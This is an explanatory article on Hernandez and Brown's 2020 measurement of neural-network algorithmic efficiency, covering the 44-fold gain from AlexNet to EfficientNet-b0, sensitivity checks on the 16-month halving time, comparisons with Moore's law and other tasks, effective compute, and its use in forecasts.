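# Hernandez and Brown's 2020 measurement of algorithmic efficiency in neural networks

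## What the paper measured and why

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown reported that the computation needed to train a neural network to a fixed accuracy on a standard image-recognition test fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months.

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown both worked at the AI company OpenAI, and the accuracy they fixed was that of AlexNet, a network from 2012. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training means showing the network examples, comparing its answers with the right ones and nudging the parameters to shrink the error. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and most networks need several. All of this is arithmetic. A single addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number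 in a training run is its training compute. For AlexNet, a count that OpenAI published in 2018 runs like this:

1.2 million images × 90 epochs × 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image × 2 × 3 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The factor of 2 is there because a multiply-add is two operations. The factor of 3 covers the forward pass, which produces an answer, and the backward pass, which calculates how to correct each parameter and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

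The images came from ImageNet, a collection of over 15 million labelled photographs built by the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li and her students. From 2010, an annual contest used a subset with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Contestants usually reported top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the model's five best guesses. Top-1 accuracy counts only the best guess.

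Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto described AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It had eight layers and 60 million parameters, and it trained for five or six days on two graphics cards. For 15.3% of images, none of the winning entry's five guesses was the right label, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The best systems had improved only marginally in the previous two years. Hsu (2025) writes in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, an account for the Computer History Museum, that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet and almost all did afterwards.

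Hernandez and Brown set their target at 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the score of a public re-implementation of AlexNet. This is lower than the 83.0% in the original AlexNet paper, probably in part because Krizhevsky and his colleagues averaged the network's predictions over ten crops of each image, while Hernandez and Brown used a single central crop.

### Why accuracy records do not add up

Hardware progress already had a measure, Moore's law. Gordon Moore's 1965 observation concerned the number of transistors on a chip, but Hernandez and Brown use the term for a doubling every two years in the computation a dollar buys. They mean the long-run rate, and they acknowledge in *AI and Efficiency*, the summary of the paper on OpenAI's website, that the actual price trend had recently slowed.

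In *AI and Compute*, the 2018 analysis that contains the AlexNet count above, Hernandez and Dario Amodei found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, or about tenfold a year. A later addendum extended the data back to 1959 and showed that compute had doubled roughly every two years until 2012, in line with Moore's law. Where a paper gave enough detail, Amodei and Hernandez counted operations directly. Otherwise they multiplied the chips' rated speed by the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. They aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, which is crude but good enough to measure growth of more than five orders of magnitude.

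*AI and Compute* named two drivers of progress besides compute, algorithms and data, and described both as difficult to track. In *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Hernandez said this had shaped what he worked on next, because compute was now well measured and the uncertainty was in the other two. He also wanted to give politicians and researchers some common evidence for deciding how much attention AI deserved, because he thought people were talking past each other.

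The available evidence on algorithmic progress was mostly a list of benchmark records, each set by a new method that scored a point or so higher than the last. Hernandez and Brown give several reasons why such a list is a poor guide to the pace of the field. The scores come in different units, such as accuracy for images and Elo points for games. Even within one unit, gains of the same size can represent very different amounts of progress. Going from 89% to 94% accuracy removes a bit under half of the errors, while the same five-point gain from 94.99% to 99.99% reduces errors by a factor of about 500.

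No common scale compares the difficulty of labelling photographs with that of playing Go, so readers need to develop a separate feel for each problem, and they have had less and less time to do it. By Hernandez and Brown's count, it took 15 years to reach human-level performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, seven years on ImageNet, and nine months on GLUE, a set of language tests.

The biggest obstacle to isolating algorithmic progress is that record scores are usually published without the amount of compute used to reach them. A team can set a record with a better idea or by running an old idea on ten times the hardware, and the published score looks the same either way. Because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing tenfold a year, the second explanation was hard to rule out.

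### Holding performance fixed

The solution to this problem comes from ordinary computer science. Any correct sorting method turns a shuffled list into the same ordered list, so the methods differ only in the work they take. Many simple ones need a number of steps that grows with the square of the list's length, n². Quicksort, published in 1962, needs about n log n on average. Ignoring constant factors, sorting a million items takes a trillion steps with the simple methods and about 20 million with Quicksort.

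Deep learning has no equivalent of the n log n formula for sorting, because a classifier never gets the job exactly right and a set of photographs has no counterpart to n, the length of the list. Researchers can still compare two methods by choosing a level of performance and measuring the compute each needs to reach it. If the old method needs C_old and the new one needs C_new, the gain in algorithmic efficiency is C_old / C_new. This fixed-target method is less general than the sorting formula, because the ratio describes only one level of performance, while n log n covers lists of every length.

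Hernandez told Koehler that he had run the experiments himself, training on the same ImageNet data each time. The numbers for the most efficient network came from its creators. Using the same data meant that one of the three drivers, better data, could not explain why a newer method did better.

Hernandez and Brown measured the cost of training because they were more interested in which systems people could produce at all than in what those systems cost to run. Running a finished model, called inference, still makes up most of the cost of a successful product, because it recurs with every use while the developer pays for training once.

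Hernandez and Brown chose AlexNet's level of accuracy because it let them measure progress over a longer period than a newer target would have. AlexNet had started the wave of interest in neural networks, and ImageNet was still in wide use seven years later. Hernandez said in the interview that it also helped that nobody had been trying to reach AlexNet's accuracy with as little training as possible. Researchers mostly wanted the best final score, and those who wanted efficiency usually wanted it at inference. The trend was therefore a by-product of other work, which he thought might make it more reliable than a number people were competing to improve.

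Hernandez and Brown measured compute in operations because, in their experience, the number of operations limited research more often than memory or communication between chips did. An operation count also doesn't depend on the speed or price of the hardware. *AI and Compute* used the same unit, so the trends from the two papers can be combined in one estimate.

Results from DawnBench, a contest run by Stanford University's DAWN research project, show how much the time and cost of training depend on hardware. Entrants had to train a network to at least 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, either as quickly as they could or as cheaply as they could on rented machines. ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, reaches about that accuracy.

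Training time is a poor measure of algorithmic efficiency because it also depends on how much hardware is used. On the leaderboard for Stanford DAWN's *ImageNet Training* contest, a team from Alibaba has two entries from March 2020 that used the same model and software. Training took 21 minutes 38 seconds and cost $7.43 on one machine, and took 2 minutes 38 seconds and cost $14.42 on sixteen. The second run was about eight times faster because it used more chips.

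Dollar cost is more informative, but it reflects several factors at once. The DAWNBench organisers' starting entry, in October 2017, cost $2,323. By September 2018 the cost had fallen 184-fold, to $12.60. (Hernandez and Brown print the later date as September 2017, evidently a slip.) Hernandez and Brown found only a 10-fold reduction in operations at the ResNet-50 level, over four years. Better algorithms account for some of the drop in price, but so do better chips, cheaper cloud computing and software that keeps the chips busier. The first run took 13 days on four graphics cards. The later one took under three hours on a TPU, a Google chip built for neural networks, and used a much shallower network, with 50 layers instead of 152. *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results* likewise attributes the first round's gains to a mixture of hardware, software and algorithms.

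The 184-fold saving also depends on which entry is the starting point. In the same month the organisers posted a second entry, run on different chips and software, that cost $1,112.64. The saving from that entry is 88-fold.

### Earlier measurements of algorithms

Hernandez and Brown draw on two earlier comparisons of algorithmic and hardware progress in older fields. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, covered solvers for Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem), game-playing programs, factoring, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. MIRI, the research institute that published the report, defined algorithmic progress as better performance for a fixed amount of hardware, whereas Hernandez and Brown fix the level of performance and measure the compute needed to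 reach it.

Hernandez and Brown point out that some estimates of algorithmic progress are calculated by subtraction. Chess programs, for example, gained about fifty Elo points a year over four decades. Grace estimated how many of those points came from faster computers and attributed the rest, about half of the total, to software. Any error in the hardware estimate therefore causes an equal error in the software estimate, and Grace describes the hardware estimates as very noisy.

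Grace also recommended treating many of the figures as optimistic, because people tend to write about the problems on which progress is fast. For example, satisfiability solvers improved by 5 to 15% a year in recent competitions, but surveys that used problems chosen after the fact showed significantly faster progress. For machine learning, Grace found steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, but warned that percentages can mislead, because a point gained near 90% may matter far more to users of translation software than one gained near 30%.

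In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, a later survey of 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers, Thompson and Sherry (2022) complain more broadly that bold claims about algorithmic progress have often relied on inadequate data or narrow problems. Narrow problems do allow clean measurement, though, and the cleanest precedent concerns a very narrow one, mixed-integer programming. This is the search for the best plan when some quantities, such as the number of factories to open, must be whole numbers.

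Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, ran twelve successive versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver, on 1,892 real-world problems using identical machines. For each pair of consecutive versions, he took the geometric mean of the ratios of their solving times on every problem that at least one of them solved. Multiplying these means gave a total speedup of over 29,000-fold. Gurobi, a rival solver, started out roughly level with the last of these versions and was 16.2 times faster by 2012. The combined speedup is about 470,000-fold, or nearly 19 doublings in 21 years, which is equivalent to solving time halving every 13 months, the rate Hernandez and Brown quote. At the pace of Moore's law, the speedup over the same period would have been about 1,500-fold.

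Hernandez and Brown raise good caveats about this result. Bixby was the chief executive of Gurobi and had an incentive to show large gains. He also stopped every run at 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours, and recorded that time if the solver had not finished. Older versions presumably hit the limit more often, so the cap makes them look faster than they were, and the true gain was probably larger. Hernandez and Brown also knew of no related field with more measured progress over the period, so this case is unlikely to be typical.

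They also call the trend surprisingly consistent. It is consistent over two decades, but the gains from individual releases were more uneven than the average suggests. A single version of CPLEX in 1998 brought a speedup of more than ten times, when its developers set out to add thirty years of theory that commercial solvers had ignored. Such progress can also stop. Bixby reports that algorithms for plain linear programming, which has no whole-number requirement, became about 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004, but that the standard algorithms had essentially not improved between then and his writing in 2012.

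The analogy with the AlexNet measurement is imperfect because Bixby's test set includes problems that some of the solvers could not finish within the limit. His total therefore includes part of the step from unsolved to solved, while Hernandez and Brown started counting only after AlexNet had shown that the target was reachable.

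## How the 44-fold figure was produced

Hernandez and Brown compared sixteen networks published between 2012 and 2019. Most were example models supplied with PyTorch, an open-source library for building neural networks. For MobileNet and ShuffleNet, two families of small networks designed for phones, they also used re-implementations that other programmers had put online.

Hernandez and Brown trained the networks with nearly the same settings. Each network processed the images in batches of 256 and adjusted its parameters after every batch. Each adjustment included 90% of the previous one (a momentum of 0.9), and a slight pull towards zero (a weight decay of 10⁻⁴) kept the parameters small. Every run lasted 90 epochs.

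The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, varied more than any other setting. VGG and GoogLeNet, two designs from 2014, started at 0.01. Networks with batch normalization, a 2015 technique that keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range, started at 0.1. For AlexNet, Hernandez and Brown kept the schedule from its original paper, in which the learning rate drops tenfold every 30 epochs. For every other network, they lowered the rate smoothly, by a factor of 1,000 in total. As a check, they tried three starting rates and three total reductions on ResNet-18, a small relative of ResNet-50, and PyTorch's suggested values did best.

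For each network they then found the first epoch at which it matched or beat their AlexNet, and calculated:

training compute = epochs to reach the target × images per epoch × operations per image

Hernandez and Brown counted only the compute used up to the epoch in which a network first matched AlexNet's accuracy. The network that needed the least compute at each date set the record, and the 16-month doubling time for efficiency is based only on those records.

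The final record holder, EfficientNet-b0, was not trained with the common settings. Its numbers came from correspondence with its designers at Google, whose recipe was quite different. In *EfficientNet*, Tan and Le (2019) used another rule for adjusting the parameters, automatically chosen distortions of the training images, and a technique that skips layers at random during training. Mingxing Tan also ran an extra experiment for Hernandez and Brown in which the warm-up, the opening phase when the learning rate climbs from zero, lasted one epoch instead of the usual five. EfficientNet-b0 reached AlexNet's accuracy in four epochs, before a five-epoch warm-up would have finished.

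### Recomputing the ratio

The appendix to the paper lists the epochs and operations for every network, which is enough to check the result. With 1.28 million images per epoch, and a factor of 3 for the forward and backward passes, the two ends of the trend are:

AlexNet: 90 × 1.28 million × 0.77 billion × 3 ≈ 2.66 × 10¹⁷

EfficientNet-b0: 4 × 1.28 million × 0.39 billion × 3 ≈ 6.0 × 10¹⁵

Dividing the first by the second cancels the image count and the factor of 3, leaving (90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39) ≈ 44.

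The appendix mislabels the unit of its absolute compute figures. It lists AlexNet's compute as 266.1 in a column headed "teraflop/s-days", but the column is really in units of 10¹⁵ operations. One teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁶ operations, so reading the figure as labelled overstates AlexNet's compute by a factor of 86. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list of the records, gives the correct figure, 3.1 teraflop/s-days.

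The appendix also counts multiply-adds, without the factor of 2 that converts them to FLOP. In the documentation for *THOP*, the counting tool that Hernandez and Brown used, Zhu (2022) lists AlexNet at 0.77 billion multiply-accumulates (another name for multiply-adds). Doubling the AlexNet total gives 5.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, close to the count that OpenAI published in 2018. The EfficientNet figure follows the same convention, so leaving out the factor of 2 does not change the ratio. Tan and Le put ResNet-50 at 4.1 billion operations per image, which matches Zhu's figure of 4.14 billion multiply-accumulates.

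The table shows the successive record holders. The last column is the product of the two before it, apart from rounding.

| Network | Date | Epochs to target | Multiply-adds per image (billions) | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from fewer operations per epoch | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
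| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

The total efficiency gain rises with every record, but its two components, the savings in epochs and in operations per image, rise and fall. GoogLeNet needed 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet, and it used less computation overall only because it reached the target in far fewer epochs. The ShuffleNets needed more epochs than GoogLeNet but very few operations per image. EfficientNet-b0 used nearly three times as many operations per image as ShuffleNet v2 but reached the target in a fifth of the epochs. By 2019, a factor of about 22 came from fewer epochs and a factor of only 2 from fewer operations per image.

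Some newer networks needed more compute than older ones. VGG-11 took 12 epochs at 7.98 billion multiply-adds per image, or 38% more compute than AlexNet. Its final accuracy was higher, but it needed more compute than AlexNet to reach every level of accuracy along the way. A widened version of ResNet-50 also needed 16% more compute than AlexNet. The standard ResNet-50 needed 2.2 times less than AlexNet, but still almost twice as much as the older GoogLeNet. Of the fifteen networks that came after AlexNet, ten set no new record for least compute. The 44-fold gain therefore applies to someone who always picked the known method that needed the least compute for this target, and a researcher who simply used the latest well-known network would have gained much less.

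### How far the details move the number

Because the target is AlexNet's final accuracy, the compute counted for AlexNet covers its entire training run, including a long stretch at the end when it was barely improving. The newer networks passed the same level early in training, while their accuracy was climbing fast and a few tenths of a point took little compute. AlexNet had reached 78.8% by epoch 62, within 0.3 points of its final accuracy. If its training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown disclose this in a footnote and say they saw no way to fix it without making the measurement much harder to explain.

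The learning-rate schedule had an even larger effect on some of the networks. In their first runs, Hernandez and Brown used the stepped schedule, and many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, just after the first tenfold cut in the rate. While the learning rate is high, a network's parameters keep overshooting good values, and the cut lets them settle. With a smooth decline, the parameters settled earlier, and the measured efficiency gains often rose two- to fourfold, with no meaningful change in final accuracy. If GoogLeNet had reached AlexNet's accuracy at epoch 31 instead of epoch 8, AlexNet would have needed only about 1.1 times as much compute as GoogLeNet, instead of 4.3 times.

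This is a large effect for what Hernandez and Brown call a minimal change, and AlexNet did not benefit from it because it kept its stepped learning-rate schedule. One could argue that the stepped schedule was part of the 2012 method, so a better schedule counts as algorithmic progress, but then some of the gain comes from the schedule and not from the newer architectures. The 44-fold figure is less affected than the points in the middle of the trend, since EfficientNet-b0 came with its own schedule, which already declined in small steps.

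The gain is also sensitive to EfficientNet-b0's count of four epochs. One more epoch would have cut the gain from 44-fold to 36-fold. Rounding up to whole epochs may instead have understated it. If the network reached the target accuracy shortly after its third epoch, the true gain would be nearly 59-fold. The shortened warm-up also matters here because it was meant specifically to speed up early learning.

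The choice of counting tool affects the figure less. An earlier release of the tool, *pytorch-OpCounter*, lists AlexNet at 0.71 billion operations, which would make the gain 41-fold. A separate tool, *ptflops* (Sovrasov, 2018), counts 0.72 billion for AlexNet and 0.41 billion for EfficientNet-b0, which gives a 40-fold gain.

All of these changes move the halving time much less than they move the ratio, because the halving time depends on the ratio's logarithm:

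halving time = months elapsed / log₂(gain)

OpenAI dates AlexNet to 1 June 2012 and EfficientNet to 28 May 2019, which is 84 months. (One table in the paper gives the period as six years, but the published rate fits seven.)

| Assumption | Gain | Halving time from the endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 44 | 15.4 months |
| AlexNet stops at epoch 62 | 30 | 17.1 months |
| EfficientNet-b0 needs five epochs | 36 | 16.3 months |
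| Operation counts from ptflops | 40 | 15.8 months |
| The three changes above combined | 22 | 18.9 months |
| Trend ends with ShuffleNet v2, after 73 months | 25 | 15.7 months |

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all six records gives a doubling time of 15.8 months, which rounds to the published 16. The last row of the table is the most reassuring, because leaving out the one network that Hernandez and Brown did not train themselves barely changes the rate. The combined case halves the gain but adds only three and a half months to the doubling time.

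The quality of the re-implementations is harder to quantify. Like AlexNet, several of the newer networks scored lower than in their original papers. GoogLeNet reached 88.0% instead of 89.9%, and ShuffleNet v1 reached a top-1 accuracy of 64.6% instead of 67.6%. Better-trained versions might have passed the target sooner, which would have raised the gains in the middle of the trend.

Hernandez and Brown think their choices, on balance, made the 44-fold figure too low. Apart from AlexNet, none of these networks had been heavily tuned for this target, so more tuning could only have improved the newer ones' results. They also believe their AlexNet started from better initial parameter values than the 2012 original, which would have helped the old method. The tuning argument is sound for the networks they trained, but weaker for EfficientNet-b0 because of the shortened warm-up.

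The figure also leaves out the compute used to design the networks. Tan and Le found EfficientNet-b0 by architecture search, in which a program proposes many designs, trains each one briefly and uses the results to propose better ones. They took their set of possible designs from *MnasNet* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), whose search trained about 8,000 candidates for five epochs each and used 64 of Google's TPU chips for four and a half days. That search took about 40,000 epochs of training, while the 44-fold figure counts only four. If the candidates were about as large as EfficientNet-b0, the search used as much compute as 225 complete AlexNet training runs. A search of that size would save compute overall only after about 230 people had trained the resulting network in place of AlexNet.

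This is a modest number for a popular design, and nobody counted the failed attempts of the other networks' designers either. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that they measured only the final run. They also note that their method misses an effect in the opposite direction, because some new techniques let a network train well under a wider range of settings, which reduces the number of failed attempts.

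### Which techniques produced the gain

Hernandez and Brown attribute the gain to five things: batch normalization, residual connections, sparsity, appropriate scaling and architecture search. There is little evidence of how much each contributed. The standard test is an ablation, in which researchers remove one technique from a successful network, retrain it and see how much worse it does. Hernandez and Brown ran a few ablations but relied mainly on less direct evidence, such as which techniques each network's designers had credited. They warn that designers have an incentive to emphasize whatever is new.

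Even a thorough set of ablations can leave most of a gain unexplained. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in AI pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Their small-scale ablations explained less than a tenfold gain.

Batch normalization has the largest reported saving. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) added it to the best ImageNet network of the time and matched that network's accuracy in 7% of the training steps, a 14-fold saving. Hernandez and Brown tried to measure its effect directly by removing it from a ShuffleNet, but the network then failed to learn. They suspect that it would have needed carefully chosen initial values. The failure suggests that batch normalization mattered, but they could not measure how much.

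Residual connections are shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. ShuffleNet and EfficientNet both have them, and Hernandez and Brown do not estimate their effect separately.

Sparsity means leaving out many of the possible connections between one layer and the next, so each layer needs fewer operations. GoogLeNet's designers named it as their main inspiration, and ShuffleNet's designers also largely credited it. Hernandez and Brown assume that ShuffleNet's whole 25-fold gain came from sparsity, batch normalization and residual connections. They credit sparsity with GoogLeNet's earlier 4.3-fold gain, which leaves a 5.8-fold gain for the other two combined.

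That split is more a way of assigning credit than a measurement. GoogLeNet differed from AlexNet in many ways besides sparsity, and it used more operations per image. Its entire gain came from needing fewer epochs, so sparsity can explain it only indirectly, perhaps by making a deeper network practical to train. The separately reported gains also don't multiply, since 14 times 4.3 is about 60, more than twice the gain ShuffleNet achieved. Hernandez and Brown caution that gains can combine in ways that are hard to predict.

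The evidence on scaling is better because it comes from a direct test. ResNet-50 is larger than it needs to be to match AlexNet's accuracy, so Hernandez and Brown shrank it in the proportions Tan and Le recommend, dividing its depth by 1.4, its width by 1.2 and its image resolution by 1.3. The smaller network reached the target with 2.1 times less compute. Tan and Le explain that operations grow in proportion to depth but with the square of width and resolution, so each image should have needed between a quarter and a third as much compute as before. Since the total saving was smaller than that, the network must have needed at least 60% more epochs. The saving would still have put ResNet-50 slightly ahead of GoogLeNet, so some of the networks that set no record may have been good designs at the wrong size.

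The last step, from ShuffleNet v2 to EfficientNet-b0, is a 1.8-fold gain credited to architecture search. There is some reason to think a search would help here, because the *MnasNet* search trained candidates for only five epochs before scoring them, which gave an advantage to networks that learn quickly at the start. If the EfficientNet search worked the same way, it selected for almost exactly what Hernandez and Brown measured. But Tan and Le attribute their results to customised training settings as well as to better architecture and scaling, and the ShuffleNet in the comparison was trained with only PyTorch's standard settings. Nobody trained the two networks with the same settings, so the gain could be due as much to the settings as to the search.

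## Turning the ratio into a rate, and using the rate in forecasts

If progress is steady, a halving time of 16 months means the compute needed for a fixed target falls by a factor of 2^(12/16), or about 1.68, every year. This rate can be compared with rates of progress in other technologies. OpenAI's summary of the paper gives doubling times of ten months for DNA sequencing, two years for transistor density and six years for solar energy. Forecasters soon projected the rate for AlexNet-level training into the future.

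### The comparison with Moore's law

At the Moore's law rate of one doubling every two years, hardware doubles three and a half times in seven years, a gain of 2^3.5, or about 11-fold. The 44-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency over the same period is about five and a half doublings.

It is easy to misread 44 as the total improvement, with hardware supplying 11 and algorithms only the remaining factor of 4. But Hernandez and Brown counted operations, which better chips do not reduce. The 11-fold gain makes each operation cheaper, while the 44-fold gain reduces the number of operations. If training AlexNet had cost $1,000 in 2012, the two gains would work out like this:

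| | 2012 hardware prices | 2019 hardware prices |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | $1,000 | $88 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | $23 | $2 |

With both the newer network and the newer chips, the cost falls nearly 500-fold, halving about every nine and a half months.

Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that Moore's law is a far more general trend. Cheaper operations help every program, while the 44-fold saving applies to one level of accuracy on one set of photographs. They used the law's original rate instead of the slower recent one. If prices had halved every two and a half years, the hardware gain would have been 7-fold. This would have widened the algorithms' lead over hardware but reduced the combined gain to about 300-fold.

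They also point out that Moore described his trend when a chip held 64 transistors, or six doublings, and that extrapolating it naively predicted personal computers and smartphones. Their own trend covers nearly as many doublings. Moore's trend is a favorable precedent to choose, since people remember his extrapolation because it held.

### The same calculation on other tasks

Hernandez and Brown repeated the calculation at ResNet-50's level of accuracy, 92.9% top-5, to see whether the rate depended on the accuracy target. They report a 10-fold efficiency gain over four years and a doubling time of 17 months, close to the 16 months for AlexNet's level.

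Those numbers do not fit together. A 10-fold gain over four years means a doubling every 14 months, while a 17-month doubling time gives only a 7-fold gain. The underlying counts favour the smaller gain. ResNet-50 trained for 90 epochs at 3.86 billion multiply-adds per image. EfficientNet-b1, a slightly larger relative of EfficientNet-b0, matched it in 71 epochs at 0.70 billion, the figure Tan and Le give:

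(90 × 3.86) / (71 × 0.70) ≈ 7

OpenAI's list of records gives 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1. The ratio of 23 is too high, apparently because the second figure leaves out the factor of 3 for the forward and backward passes. The length of the period is also uncertain, since Hernandez and Brown elsewhere put the gap between ResNet-50 and EfficientNet at three and a half years. A gain of 7 or 10 over either period gives a doubling time between 13 and 17 months, so their conclusion that the two levels improved at similar rates still holds.

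Progress looked faster outside image recognition. On a standard English-to-French translation test, Hernandez and Brown compared two older systems, Seq2Seq and Google's GNMT, with the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. For Go, they compared two DeepMind programs. For the team video game Dota 2, they compared OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions, with a second version that OpenAI trained from scratch.

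| Older system | Newer system | Calculation | Gain | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | Transformer (base) | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) | 61 | 3 years | 6 months |
| GNMT | Transformer (big) | 1.4 × 10²⁰ / (0.68 × 2.3 × 10¹⁹) | 9 | 1 year | 4 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 4.4 × (700,000 / 390,000) | 8 | 1 year | 4 months |
| OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five Rerun | Reported directly | 5 | 2 months | 25 days |

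In the translation rows, 0.20 and 0.68 are the fractions of its training run that the Transformer needed to match the older system. As with AlexNet, the older system's compute covers its whole run. Counting the Transformer's whole run too would cut the gains to 12-fold and 6-fold, but this would understate them, because the fully trained Transformer was better than the older system. In the Go row, AlphaZero's full training used 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's, and AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 steps.

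Hernandez and Brown say that the Go and Dota results belong to a different regime, because they cover short periods and mostly reflect the work of one research group, not a whole field. A team's first successful run usually includes a lot of waste, which the same team can quickly remove in a second run, but only once. At the Dota rate, the gain over a year would be about 25,000-fold. The Dota comparison was also uneven, because the game's publisher changed the rules about every two weeks during the original ten months of training, while the rerun used only the final version. The interval is uncertain too, since OpenAI's summary gives three months, which would make the doubling time 39 days.

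But efficiency gains in Go could slow greatly from their initial pace and still exceed those in image recognition. A further 3-fold gain over the next five years would bring the total for Go to 24-fold in six years, compared with about 23-fold at the ImageNet rate.

All of these tasks had attracted heavy investment, and researchers agreed that AI had made great progress on them. Hernandez and Brown expected similar rates on other tasks of this kind, but thought that the same techniques might bring only small gains elsewhere, for example on some reasoning tasks.

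### Effective compute

Because algorithmic gains multiply with growth in physical compute, Hernandez and Brown combined their result with the trend from *AI and Compute*. The product is effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. For the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018, they calculated:

300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

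They used 25 instead of 44 because the compute trend ended in 2018, when ShuffleNet v2 still held the efficiency record.

The 7.5 million is how many times more compute a developer would have needed to reach 2018 capabilities by enlarging 2012 models, with more parameters, more data and some tuning, but no new ideas. Hernandez and Brown first considered asking what an elite team from 2012 could have done with far more compute, but nobody can observe that. OpenAI's summary compares the adjustment to correcting for inflation. An operation in 2019 accomplished more than one in 2012, so the raw totals are not directly comparable.

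Hernandez and Brown call this estimate more speculative than the rest of the paper. The 300,000 comes from very large systems such as AlphaZero, while the 25 comes from image classifiers small enough to run on a phone. Multiplying them assumes that efficiency improved about as much for the large systems as for the classifiers. The 300,000 is also open to question, because Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later found that *AI and Compute* had overestimated the growth of compute.

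The calculation also shows that better algorithms contributed more than Moore's law over these years, but that both contributed much less than the use of more chips. Hernandez and Brown split the factor of 300,000 into cheaper hardware and everything else, meaning bigger budgets and more chips working in parallel. At the original Moore's law rate, six years of cheaper hardware supply a factor of 8, which leaves 37,500 for the rest. Of the roughly 23 doublings in effective compute, about 15 came from spending and parallelism, fewer than 5 from algorithms and 3 from cheaper hardware.

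Hernandez and Brown nevertheless thought that 25 was probably too low, mainly because their method starts counting only after someone has reached the target. AlexNet itself needed far less compute than its predecessors would have needed to match it, and the 44 excludes that saving. They give the example of DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games. Simply scaling it up to the level of AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top Go professional, could easily have taken 1,000 or more times as much compute as AlphaGo used. The saving over brute-force search is astronomical.

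This argument is convincing about the direction of the bias but gives little indication of its size. Nobody trained the enormous DQN, and one can make a ratio as large as one likes by choosing a baseline nobody would use. Hernandez and Brown recognise this problem and recommend plotting performance against compute for both methods when a single ratio stops being meaningful. Researchers can also use such a curve, called a scaling law, to estimate how much compute an old method would need to reach a level of performance it never achieved.

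### Extrapolation and the efficiency tracker

Hernandez and Brown declined to say whether the trend would continue, because they thought a credible forecast would take a substantial project of its own. But they said their results justified a modest shift towards expecting faster progress in the short term, and potentially a large shift in the long term if the rate held.

Hernandez and Brown also cite evidence that such rates depend on growing effort. Private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. They quote an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping up the doubling in Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Anyone who extrapolates the 16-month rate is therefore also making an assumption about future research budgets.

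Hernandez and Brown wrote that gains of only about 2-fold every five years, or 15% a year, would be a sign that progress had slowed. Doubling every 16 months gives about a 13-fold gain in five years. The two rates differ enough that even a crude measurement could distinguish them.

OpenAI set up a public tracker that could have supplied the data. VentureBeat reported at the launch that the company hoped tracking the most efficient models would help identify candidates for scaling up. The tracker covered two levels of accuracy on ImageNet and two on translation, and other researchers could submit new records with their calculations. According to the repository's metadata, OpenAI created it on 13 April 2020 and last updated it on 1 June. A copy from 2025 contains only the twelve original entries, all from the paper, and the folder for supporting calculations contains only a placeholder.

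### The rate in forecasts

The most influential forecast to use the paper was a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors" by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much compute this would take with 2020 methods, mostly by comparison with the human brain and with evolution. Then she projected how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount, and how quickly lower prices and larger budgets would increase the compute a developer could buy. Her median date was about 2050.

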